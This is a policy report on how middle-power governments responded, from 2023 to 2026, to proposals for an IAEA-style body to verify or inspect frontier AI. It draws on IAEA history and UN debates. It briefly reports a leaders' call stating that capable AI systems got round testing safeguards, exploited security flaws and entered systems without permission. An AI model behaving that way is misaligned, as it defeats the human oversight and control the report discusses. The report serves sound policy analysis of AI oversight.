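# Middle-power positions on an IAEA-style verification body for frontier AI, 2023–2026

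## What the IAEA does, and what inspection powers over AI would mean

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Other countries face the risks of those models but have little say in how the companies make or test them, which raises the question of who may check the companies' work.

Since June 2023 the UN Secretary-General and others have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposal matters most to middle powers. Diplomats use that term loosely, but here it means any state with diplomatic or economic weight except the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI. Britain, France and Russia therefore count as middle powers, although all three have nuclear weapons.

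IAEA inspectors cannot go wherever they like, although people discussing an "IAEA for AI" tend to assume inspectors who can. States built up the agency's powers in stages over forty years, and at each stage a state had to agree before anyone could visit.

### How the IAEA gets its access

Article XII of the IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, provides for inspections in only two situations: projects that the Agency assists, and arrangements where the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, meaning its system of declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspections. In those situations, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. A country could therefore join the Agency without accepting inspections. Article III adds that the Agency must work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

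Under the statute, inspectors report a state's breach of its undertakings to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the Agency's materials back, and the member states together can suspend the state's membership rights. These are the Agency's only penalties. No state has a veto on the Board, though some seats are reserved for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

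A general duty to accept inspectors came later, with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear energy, and the states with weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded "growing frustration" among non-nuclear states over the disarmament promise. Any government considering a similar bargain over AI can examine how this one has worked.

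Each non-nuclear state then signs its own comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had such agreements in May 2023.

For two decades inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, partly next to sites they were inspecting. The Board responded in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it declare far more about their nuclear industry and open more places to inspectors. The IAEA needed new legal authority for this, so the protocol is a separate agreement that a state may decline. The IAEA counted 191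 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, of which 144 also had the protocol.

The additional protocol changes what inspectors can report. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

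The Agency can also request a special inspection, though it rarely does. If it considers a state's information inadequate, it may ask for access to further records or places, including places the state never declared. The state must consult with the Agency and is supposed to agree. If it does not, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to give it without delay. Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, counts only two attempts, one in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request, and one in North Korea in 1993.

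None of this binds the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the treaty does not require them to have safeguards agreements. All five have instead volunteered lists of civil facilities from which the IAEA can choose. The American list leaves out anything of direct national security significance. It has included more than 250 facilities licensed by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The NRC reports that the IAEA currently takes accounting data from four of them and has inspected twelve since 1980.

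NPT inspectors visit states without nuclear weapons to check that they don't acquire them. Middle powers that want an AI agency usually want it to inspect laboratories in the leading AI countries instead. Nuclear breaches can ultimately be referred to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, each hold a veto. A literal copy of the IAEA system would therefore inspect countries such as Brazil and Finland, but would see only what the United States and China chose to offer.

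### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea (DPRK) went through most of this process in a single year. It had joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said technicians had separated the plutonium in one operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods of an experimental reactor at Nyongbyon.

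Inspectors took samples, and by July the results were inconsistent. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, explained the problem in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The waste North Korea had presented pointed to plutonium it had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste it had not shown the inspectors. Blix compared the two samples to mismatched gloves, which meant that two more gloves had to exist. The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several campaigns, but it could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

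A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the Agency looked for the waste. Satellite pictures from a third party pointed to two sites at Nyongbyon. One was a building that two officials had visited in September 1992. It had been described to them as single-storey, with military equipment inside, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

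The Agency first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would accept more readily. North Korea answered that both sites were military and objected to the use of a third party's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The Board saw the photographs in closed session and on 25 February, without a vote, called for access. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) conveyed to the Security Council that finding and the finding that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

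The Council called on North Korea to comply. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes what followed. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, but in May 1994 it unloaded the reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the history of its fuel. It left the IAEA in June. A deal with the United States froze the main plants from October 1994. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea ordered them out in December 2002, but by the IAEA's own account it had "never had the complete picture".

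The inspectors' scientific methods worked quickly, revealing the first discrepancy less than three months after North Korea's declaration. But North Korea refused them access to the first sites it wanted to keep closed. Because it was legally required to open those sites, its refusal was a breach, but the legal duty could not force it to comply. Luck also helped the inspectors a good deal, because the waste was bulky and a third party was willing to share its photographs.

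### A scale of powers for an AI body

"An IAEA for AI" could thus mean bodies of very different strength. The table ranks seven inspection powers, roughly by how much each requires a state or developer to give up.

| Power | What the body may do | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Sum up the evidence on abilities and risks | An expert panel reports on whether models can help people make biological weapons |
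| Standards | Publish common rules and methods | A shared rule on how securely companies must store model weights, the files that make up a trained model |
| Incident reporting | Collect notices of failures and near-misses | A developer reports that thieves have copied a model's weights |
| Voluntary evaluation | Test a model when its developer agrees | A government AI safety institute probes a new model for hacking skill before release |
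| Verification | Check from outside that a party keeps an agreed rule | Inspectors compare declared training runs with a data centre's records of chip use |
| Compelled access | See models, records or sites that the holder may not lawfully refuse to show | A team examines a model that a company uses only internally, over the company's objection |
| Enforcement | Impose a cost for a breach | States stop selling advanced chips to a country that hides a training run |

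Evaluation differs from verification, though people often confuse them. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and it can verify compliance only if there is already an agreed rule for the model to meet. Most testing by government institutes today happens because the developer allows it. Verification can also be voluntary. The IAEA, for example, verifies material at American plants because the United States offered them for inspection. Access is compelled when refusing it would break an obligation, but inspectors may still be kept out, as they were in North Korea.

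Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how a body might move up this scale. He starts with national law, which would require companies to notify their government before any training run above a set amount of computing power, such as the 10^26 operations named in a US executive order then in force. Auditors would later receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and in time inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware. An international agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. It would first run evaluations, then develop safeguards and monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections. As a sanction, states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

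### How to sort the governments

Officials seldom distinguish between these powers, so this report classifies their governments' positions by fixed criteria. A government has endorsed the idea if its head of state or government, a minister or an official text has publicly supported an international AI body able to verify or inspect, even without mentioning the IAEA. Asking other states to explore such a body counts as endorsement, though it does not commit anyone to a design. A government has hedged if it addressed the question by either showing interest without committing itself or proposing something weaker. It has rejected the idea only if it publicly opposed such a body or binding international oversight of AI in general. Governments that did none of these are classified as silent.

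Signing a declaration shows support only for what the text contains, so a state that signs one praising cooperation has not endorsed inspections. A vote for a scientific panel does not by itself show a government's position on inspections either. The date of a signature or vote also matters, because a new government may drop its predecessor's position.

A government may be silent because its foreign ministry has nobody who works on AI or is waiting for a larger ally to move first, not because it rejects the idea. When a leader's signature is missing from a text, outsiders cannot tell whether the leader declined to sign or was never asked.

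### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most authors who discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits.

Agreement on the danger of atomic weapons did not lead to inspections in 1946, when the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. This weakens one objection to the IAEA comparison, which is that experts and ministers still differ over what advanced AI might do and how soon, whereas nobody disputed what an atomic bomb does after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues as reported by Hatz, it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The NPT came two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number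 of nuclear-armed states. On this account, the superpowers' shared interest mattered more than general alarm, and Boudreaux and colleagues do not yet see a similar basis for agreement on AI.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives a more hopeful reply. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he argues that hardly any government wants AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easier to build. States could write minimum rules on those points and audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power against them. He admits that such rules might cover only the most egregious risks.

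Another objection to the nuclear analogy is that an AI model is a file, which is harder to track than a heavy, radioactive material like uranium. Private companies hold the models, anyone with access can copy them, and developers improve them faster than diplomats negotiate. Defenders of the analogy answer that frontier AI depends on physical hardware. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item under nuclear export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. He projected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, and one ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing advanced chips.

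An agency could use hardware controls to learn who is training large models and where, but it could learn much less about what those people then do with them. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once someone steals or publishes a model's weights, controlling the hardware that trained it comes too late. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, concede both points although they favour governing AI through its hardware. Belfield says his case weakens if better algorithms cut the need for computing power, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites. Brundage expects an agency to keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top thousand. An agency might also never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which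 was long enough to negotiate, but some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, leaving far less time to respond.

Critics also point to the IAEA's own record, and Iran is a recent example. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and within days Israel and the United States were bombing its nuclear sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors have since reached only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which they should normally check every month. In November 2026 Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy,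 2026).

The formal process has also moved slowly. On 10 June 2026, the Board repeated its finding in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. A year after the original finding called for a report to the Security Council, the resolution still did not specify when the report would be sent or what it would contain.

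Brundage concludes from Iran that an agency can supply facts that rivals accept and still not settle what to do about a state that will not follow the rules. Writing while "bombs are still falling", he said that hardly anyone doubts the inspectors' main findings there. He thinks an AI agency may be necessary but is sure it would not be sufficient. That seems right, and it is a better defence of such an agency than citing the many states in good standing with the IAEA, since many of them never wanted a bomb.

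Few of the proposals in Hatz's review would copy the IAEA whole. Many would combine parts of it with parts of other bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Civil Aviation Organization. Even under a mixed design, most middle powers would have little to bargain with. In the 1960s, several non-nuclear states could have built bombs, so it was worth offering them something in return for a promise not to. Few middle powers can credibly threaten to build frontier AI. The inducement in Belfield's scheme is access to advanced chips, which is controlled mainly by the United States and the few places that make the chips and the machines needed to produce them. That inducement would get importing countries to comply, but it would give no one leverage over the United States.

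## The Secretary-General's proposal and the first government replies

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General since 2017, has been the most prominent advocate of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. In his speeches on the idea from 2023 to 2025, he never specified what the agency could require a company or a state to show it, so governments had to guess at the details.

### What Guterres asked for

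At a press conference in June 2023, Guterres said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", according to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*. He added that he had no authority to create one because that was up to the UN's 193 member states. He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and, "even if limited", had "some regulatory functions".

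The Secretary-General did not mention inspectors, and his next remarks suggest a different approach. He worried that norms for AI could be out of date a day after governments set them. He wanted a constant process in which governments, companies and others would keep agreeing on soft law, meaning non-binding norms and codes of conduct. Inspectors would have very little to check under a voluntary code that keeps changing.

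Guterres gave the fullest version of the proposal on 18 July 2023, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI (official record: UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). He welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise, which he thought governments badly lacked.

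In these speeches, Guterres came closest to proposing inspection when he spoke of "monitoring". The IAEA monitors nuclear material as part of its safeguards, but a body can also monitor a technology by reading published research. Guterres did not say what the entity would monitor or whether a company could refuse to cooperate.

Guterres also named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models for the proposed body. Their powers differ greatly. ICAO sets standards for air travel and audits how well states oversee their airlines, while the IPCC summarizes climate science and does not carry out inspections. A government could therefore welcome the proposal while picturing anything from an expert panel to an inspectorate. This ambiguity probably made the proposal easier to welcome, but it also makes a friendly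 reply weak evidence of support for inspections.

In the same speech he conceded that private companies lead the field and that AI tools can move around the world "while leaving very little trace", two common objections to the nuclear comparison.

Guterres repeated the list of models in his opening speech to the General Assembly on 19 September 2023. He said there were "many different models" for a new body and promised an advisory body that would make recommendations by the end of the year. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report with only one of the three models, an organisation "akin to the International Atomic Energy Agency", which may help explain why people remember the proposal as an "IAEA for AI".

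Guterres proposed no treaty, deadline or right of access for the most capable civilian models. He was more specific about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In the July speech he called for states to finish negotiating a legally binding ban on them by 2026, and he repeated that call in 2024 and 2025.

### From an agency to a panel and a dialogue

The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended lighter arrangements rather than an agency at that stage, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. Its members thought governments might have to consider a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

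Member states committed to the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel's power is scientific assessment, the weakest on the scale set out earlier. The dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026, gives every country a seat but no power over the others.

Guterres adjusted his requests to what states would accept. When he next briefed the Security Council on AI, in December 2024, he mentioned the new entity only as something he had welcomed in 2023. He urged members to "move swiftly" on the panel and the dialogue, according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). By September 2025 he had stopped mentioning the entity. His four priorities for the Council that month were human control over the use of force, rules for AI systems, especially their military uses,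 protection against false information, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. He echoed the 2023 proposal only in remarking that the world had handled dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions.

Guterres raised verification himself at a press conference on 16 September 2026, saying that isolated, "unverifiable" pauses would not be enough. He also welcomed that month's call by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission for UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification". His objection implies that someone would have to check a pause, but it leaves open who would do so and with what right of access. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so any follow-up will fall to his successor.

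### July 2023: nobody repeats the call

Guterres had credited the idea of a new entity to "some Member States". Thirteen governments other than the United States and China spoke in the Council after him, and none of them is on record there as calling for one.

Mozambique came closest to the Secretary-General's proposal. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, wanted states to negotiate "an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor" the use of AI, but only if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The advisory body reached a similar position fourteen months later. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a government that doubts the danger, and it avoids paying for an inspectorate that may prove unnecessary. But states took forty years to build up the IAEA's powers. If an AI body took even ten, a treaty negotiated only after such evidence emerged could easily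 come too late.

Gabon's representative asked the UN to develop "a regulatory framework with appropriate control mechanisms", with the UN as guarantor. She spoke in French, in which *contrôle* can mean checking as well as control, so she may have meant something closer to verification than the English record suggests. Ecuador argued that ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and called for a legally binding international framework. Its representative did not say how states' compliance would be checked, and he turned next to autonomous weapons.

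The other governments asked for less:

- The United Arab Emirates wanted agreed rules "before it is too late" but warned in the same speech against overregulating AI, which it thought would hurt emerging economies most.
- Malta offered to work on a global agreement on common standards.
- Ghana suggested that states voluntarily notify one another about their AI-enabled systems, to avoid conflicts that nobody intended.
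- Britain, Japan and France mostly pointed to work they were already leading or supporting, such as Britain's planned summit on AI safety and the talks on AI that Japan had started in the Group of Seven.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also gave the cautious governments a practical argument for going slowly. He told the Council that no standards or even best practices existed for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, so companies knew far more about their models than governments did. In his view, any sensible regulation had to start with the ability to evaluate a system, and an approach that started with "grand policy ideas" that nobody could back with measurements would fail. Clark spoke for a company that an agency would inspect, so he had an interest in whether evaluation or regulation came first. He was still right that inspectors need a test before they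 can say whether a model passes it. But governments can develop tests and negotiate access at the same time, and an agreement on access would help the testers.

### December 2024: a regulator for hardware

The United States chaired the next of the three debates, on 19 December 2024. By then governments had the Global Digital Compact, which was easier to support than an IAEA-style body, and most praised it.

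Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, went further, saying she did not want rivalry between states to rule out the "eventual adoption" of "a new international regulatory body" for the hardware behind AI. She did not specify the hardware, but she probably meant chips and data centres, which Belfield and Brundage also propose that an agency track. A body that regulates chips has to know where they are, so her proposal came closer to verification than most, though it was brief and set no date. She was warmer about an expert panel like the IPCC, which she called an interesting idea.

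Mozambique's foreign minister no longer raised a treaty to monitor AI in general, and asked for legally binding standards only on the use of AI in armed conflict and against states' sovereignty. Malta mentioned "independent oversight mechanisms" for military AI. Algeria wanted "transparent protocols" for cooperation on AI safety. Separately, it asked for international mechanisms for expertise in AI security, in which developing countries would be more than observers. South Korea's representative warned that danger could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Loss of control is the risk that advocates of inspection cite most often, but he concluded only that countries should cooperate across borders.

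Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said the Council would have to use its collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". No other government took up the idea of enforcement, and the US administration was about to change.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the Council's invited experts, predicted that free, open-source models would dominate and asked governments not to hinder them. If he was right, inspecting developers might not work, because inspectors would be examining a model that anyone could already download and change. Two years on, the strongest models still belong to companies that keep them closed, and the best open ones are some months behind. An inspectorate would therefore have some time, though not much, to study a new ability before it became freely available.

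### September 2025: a scientist asks for verification

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third debate, which opened on 24 September 2025 with many heads of state and ministers present. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript of the first day.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued for verification, which governments had not done. He said that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions, so countries would need agreements on its use. Because countries might not trust one another, he said, "if we want to have agreements, they need to be verifiable". He added that this would mean developing new technology, "just like we did for nuclear", and that researchers were already working on software and hardware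 methods.

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, answered him directly. A former data protection lawyer, she agreed that nobody could supervise AI systems unless their algorithms were transparent, and she called the lack of trust between countries an obstacle. But she asked the Council only for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI and security.

Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, went further, arguing that the Council should promote international standards that ensure "independent auditing of artificial intelligence systems". He said that the private development of AI "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny" and called the lack of regulation a systemic risk. An audit against a standard counts as verification in this report. He did not say who would appoint the auditors or whether a company could refuse them.

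Cambodia supported a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General, the closest any government came that day to backing the entity proposed in 2023. It described the body's purpose only in general terms, saying it would "ensure effective governance", protect peace and promote development. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, recalled that earlier generations had built institutions to govern nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. He said AI now required "new mechanisms", but did not describe them.

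Morocco suggested borrowing from a different part of the nuclear system, Security Council resolution 1540. The resolution, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, obliges every state to pass and enforce its own laws to prevent this. An AI version would be binding, and the Council could impose it without a treaty. But it would rely on each government to police its own territory, and Morocco was concerned with terrorists and other non-state groups, not the companies that build the models.

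Several African governments were more concerned about who controls AI than about who inspects it. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". His main remedies were agreed norms, technology transfer and a worldwide survey of military AI. His concern could also support inspections, since they would give outsiders some influence over those countries and companies.

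Britain, which had held the first of these debates, now had the largest government team studying advanced models. Its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that the only way forward was resilience, by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. He offered the work of Britain's AI Security Institute and the report that Bengio chairs.

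Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stated the new American position, which was to "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. China's vice foreign minister supported a central role for the UN and mentioned his country's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation.

When the debate resumed the next day, Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development, according to the second transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. His examples were systems that improve themselves, copy themselves without human help, or assist in making weapons of mass destruction. Nobody else in the debates discussed here proposed such concrete limits for frontier AI. An inspector could in principle check some of them, though the minister did not propose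 one. Ukraine's foreign minister quoted President Zelensky as saying that rules on AI in weapons were "just as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons", but the minister himself noted that AI crosses borders far more easily than those weapons do. Belarus endorsed China's proposed organisation and hoped that states would quickly agree on ways to control AI.

### Was the Security Council the right place to ask?

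Some governments thought the Security Council should not lead this discussion. In 2023 Brazil warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Ghana said that work on principles "should not be the preserve of the Security Council". Russia objected in 2024 and again in 2025, when it complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might use it to lock in their technological lead. Its representative also attacked the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France for leaving out most developing countries, and asked "who will decide what is responsible use and what is not" if a small group writes the rules.

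Russia has its own reasons for keeping AI out of the Council, where its opponents can confront it. The question is still fair, and any inspectorate would have to answer it, because a government that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to admit inspectors.

All three debates were formally about peace and security, so speakers spent much of their time on autonomous weapons, disinformation and the use of AI in peacekeeping. A government that said nothing about inspecting AI companies may have thought the topic was outside the debate's scope. But Guterres had proposed a body with monitoring functions in 2023, and Bengio had asked for verifiable agreements in 2025, each before any government took the floor.

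### How far each government went

Apart from the United States and China, 34 governments gave a total of 50 speeches in 2023, in 2024 and on the first day of the 2025 debate. The table shows the strongest international power over AI that each government asked for, excluding proposals on autonomous weapons. It includes all 34, even those with little diplomatic weight, to avoid an arbitrary cutoff.

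The UN produced the 2025 transcript with speech recognition, so its wording may contain small errors. It also labels a speaker who appears to represent Liechtenstein as Lithuanian. The Albania entry paraphrases the press summary in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

| Government | Year | Place on the scale | Words used |
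|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 2025 | Verification, by unnamed auditors | "independent auditing of artificial intelligence systems" |
| Gabon | 2023 | Unclear, perhaps verification | "appropriate control mechanisms" |
| Mozambique | 2023 | Unclear, perhaps verification | "govern and monitor its use" |
| Ecuador | 2024 | New body, powers unstated | "a new international regulatory body" |
| Cambodia | 2025 | New body, powers unstated | "to ensure effective governance" |
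| Ghana | 2023 | Reporting, voluntary | "voluntary information-sharing and notifications" |
| Albania | 2023 | Standards | Standards for responsible behaviour by states |
| Algeria | 2024 | Standards | "transparent protocols" |
| Denmark | 2025 | Standards | "a cohesive global framework for AI governance" |
| France | 2023 | Standards | "the standards of tomorrow" |
| Guyana | 2025 | Standards | "inclusive and equitable international standards" |
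| Japan | 2024 | Standards | "interoperability among different AI governance frameworks" |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2025 | Standards | "international standards and regulations" |
| Liechtenstein | 2025 | Standards, on disinformation | "Regulation is also needed" |
| Malta | 2023 | Standards | "a global agreement on common standards" |
| Montenegro | 2025 | Standards | "norms and guidelines" |
| Morocco | 2025 | Standards, against non-state groups | "a similar approach to that of its Resolution 1540" |
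| Pakistan | 2025 | Standards | "global normative standards and legal guardrails" |
| Poland | 2025 | Standards | "transparent principles" |
| Russia | 2024 | Standards, set by states | "universal agreements in which States play the lead role" |
| Sierra Leone | 2025 | Standards | "global norms and principles" |
| Somalia | 2025 | Standards | "clear global standards" |
| South Korea | 2025 | Standards | "common global norms" |
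| Switzerland | 2023 | Standards | "a common framework" |
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 | Standards | "commonly agreed upon rules to govern AI" |
| Bangladesh | 2025 | Scientific assessment | "an independent international scientific panel" |
| Britain | 2025 | Scientific assessment | "the International AI Safety Report" |
| Slovenia | 2025 | Scientific assessment | "regular briefings by the Secretary General" |
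| Brazil | 2023 | None specified | "a structured, long-term discussion" |
| Fiji | 2025 | None specified | "a global governance architecture" |
| Greece | 2025 | None specified | "new mechanisms" |
| Netherlands | 2025 | None specified | "accountability mechanisms" |
| Portugal | 2025 | None specified | "innovation must be at the service of humanity" |
| Yemen | 2025 | None specified | "good governance" |

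Of the 34 governments, only Ecuador and Cambodia called for a new international body, and only Panama called for independent audits. None asked for inspections, compelled access or an agency modelled on the IAEA. Nineteen wanted standards of some kind, but often offered no more than a phrase about norms or frameworks.

No government in these three debates endorsed the idea under the criteria set out earlier, which require support for an international body that can verify or inspect. Panama asked for checks without naming a body to carry them out, and Ecuador and Cambodia asked for a body but did not specify any checks. These three governments count as hedging, as do Gabon and Mozambique. Only the United States clearly rejected international control.

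The five governments at the top of the table have no frontier AI companies to inspect and little to offer the countries that have them. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have far more expertise and closer ties to the leading developers, asked the Council for less.

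## Governments that called for an institution able to verify

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, 20 governments endorsed an international body able to verify or inspect. They did so in a short appeal for tighter control of frontier AI, launched by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Leaders from 18 other countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. No government had endorsed such a body in the Security Council debates of 2023 to 2025.

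### The text of the call

The leaders began with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies, then explained why they were alarmed. Capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited security flaws and entered real-world systems without permission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which carries the full text. Scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. The leaders insisted that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and they made demands of three groups:

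- Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should work towards common standards and tell one another about serious safety incidents. Every region should be able to draw on scientific expertise and on evaluations it can trust.
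- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which stronger safeguards or consultations are meant to begin.

### What the wording asks for

The leaders asked companies to make testing "mandatory", but companies cannot make law, so the demand as written is for voluntary testing. A company can require its own staff to run tests and then drop the rule when a competitor is about to release something first. Testing becomes compulsory for every company only when a government legislates, and no signatory promised to do that.

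The word "pre-deployment" narrows the scope further. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. A test timed to the release would come after internal use had begun, and would miss unreleased models altogether.

The leaders asked for "sufficient access to assess risks", which ties access to a purpose. That is sensible, because an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns little about how its developer trained or safeguarded it. But the leaders did not say who decides what access is sufficient or which evaluators are qualified. The company holds the model, so in practice it would decide. The IAEA's Board can rule that access is essential in a dispute over nuclear access, but the leaders gave nobody that role for AI.

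A government that agrees to "explore creating" an institution commits to very little. It could attend a few meetings, conclude that a new institution is a bad idea, and still have kept its commitment. The leaders also asked UN members to build on what exists, so a government could argue for giving more work to the UN's scientific panel or policy dialogue instead of creating a new institution.

The phrase "enable verification" goes beyond what governments had asked for in the Council. It can mean that the institution sends its own inspectors, or that it develops methods and trains people while somebody else does the checking. Stubb leaned towards the weaker meaning when he explained the proposal in Finnish. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he wanted international bodies, in the plural, that could set standards and follow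 their verification. This suggests that others, perhaps national AI institutes, would do the checking while the international bodies oversaw it. He was firmer than the text in urging UN members to act so that such bodies would exist, not merely to explore the idea.

Journalists tended to make the proposal sound stronger than it was. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a body that would "verify compliance". A summary from the Norwegian news agency NTB, reproduced in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), described an institution that would summon states that cross the agreed limits. In the proposal's English text, a threshold concerns what a model can do, and states would meet to discuss it even if no one had broken a rule.

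Meeting at a threshold may be the most useful idea in the call, because it would oblige governments to talk as soon as a danger appears. But it requires more verification than the leaders asked for, since someone has to know when a model has passed the threshold. If a company built such a model and kept it for internal use, states would have no reason to meet unless the company reported it or an outsider had a right to inspect it.

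| Wording | Addressed to | Place on the scale of powers |
|---|---|---|
| "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Companies | Voluntary evaluation, unless governments legislate |
| "sufficient access to assess risks" | Companies | Voluntary evaluation; compelled access only if a law gives evaluators a right to it |
| "common standards" | Governments and regional organisations | Standards |
| "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Governments and regional organisations | Incident reporting |
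| "enable verification" | UN member states | Verification, by unnamed checkers |
| "convene states" | UN member states | Consultation, which gives the institution no power over anyone |

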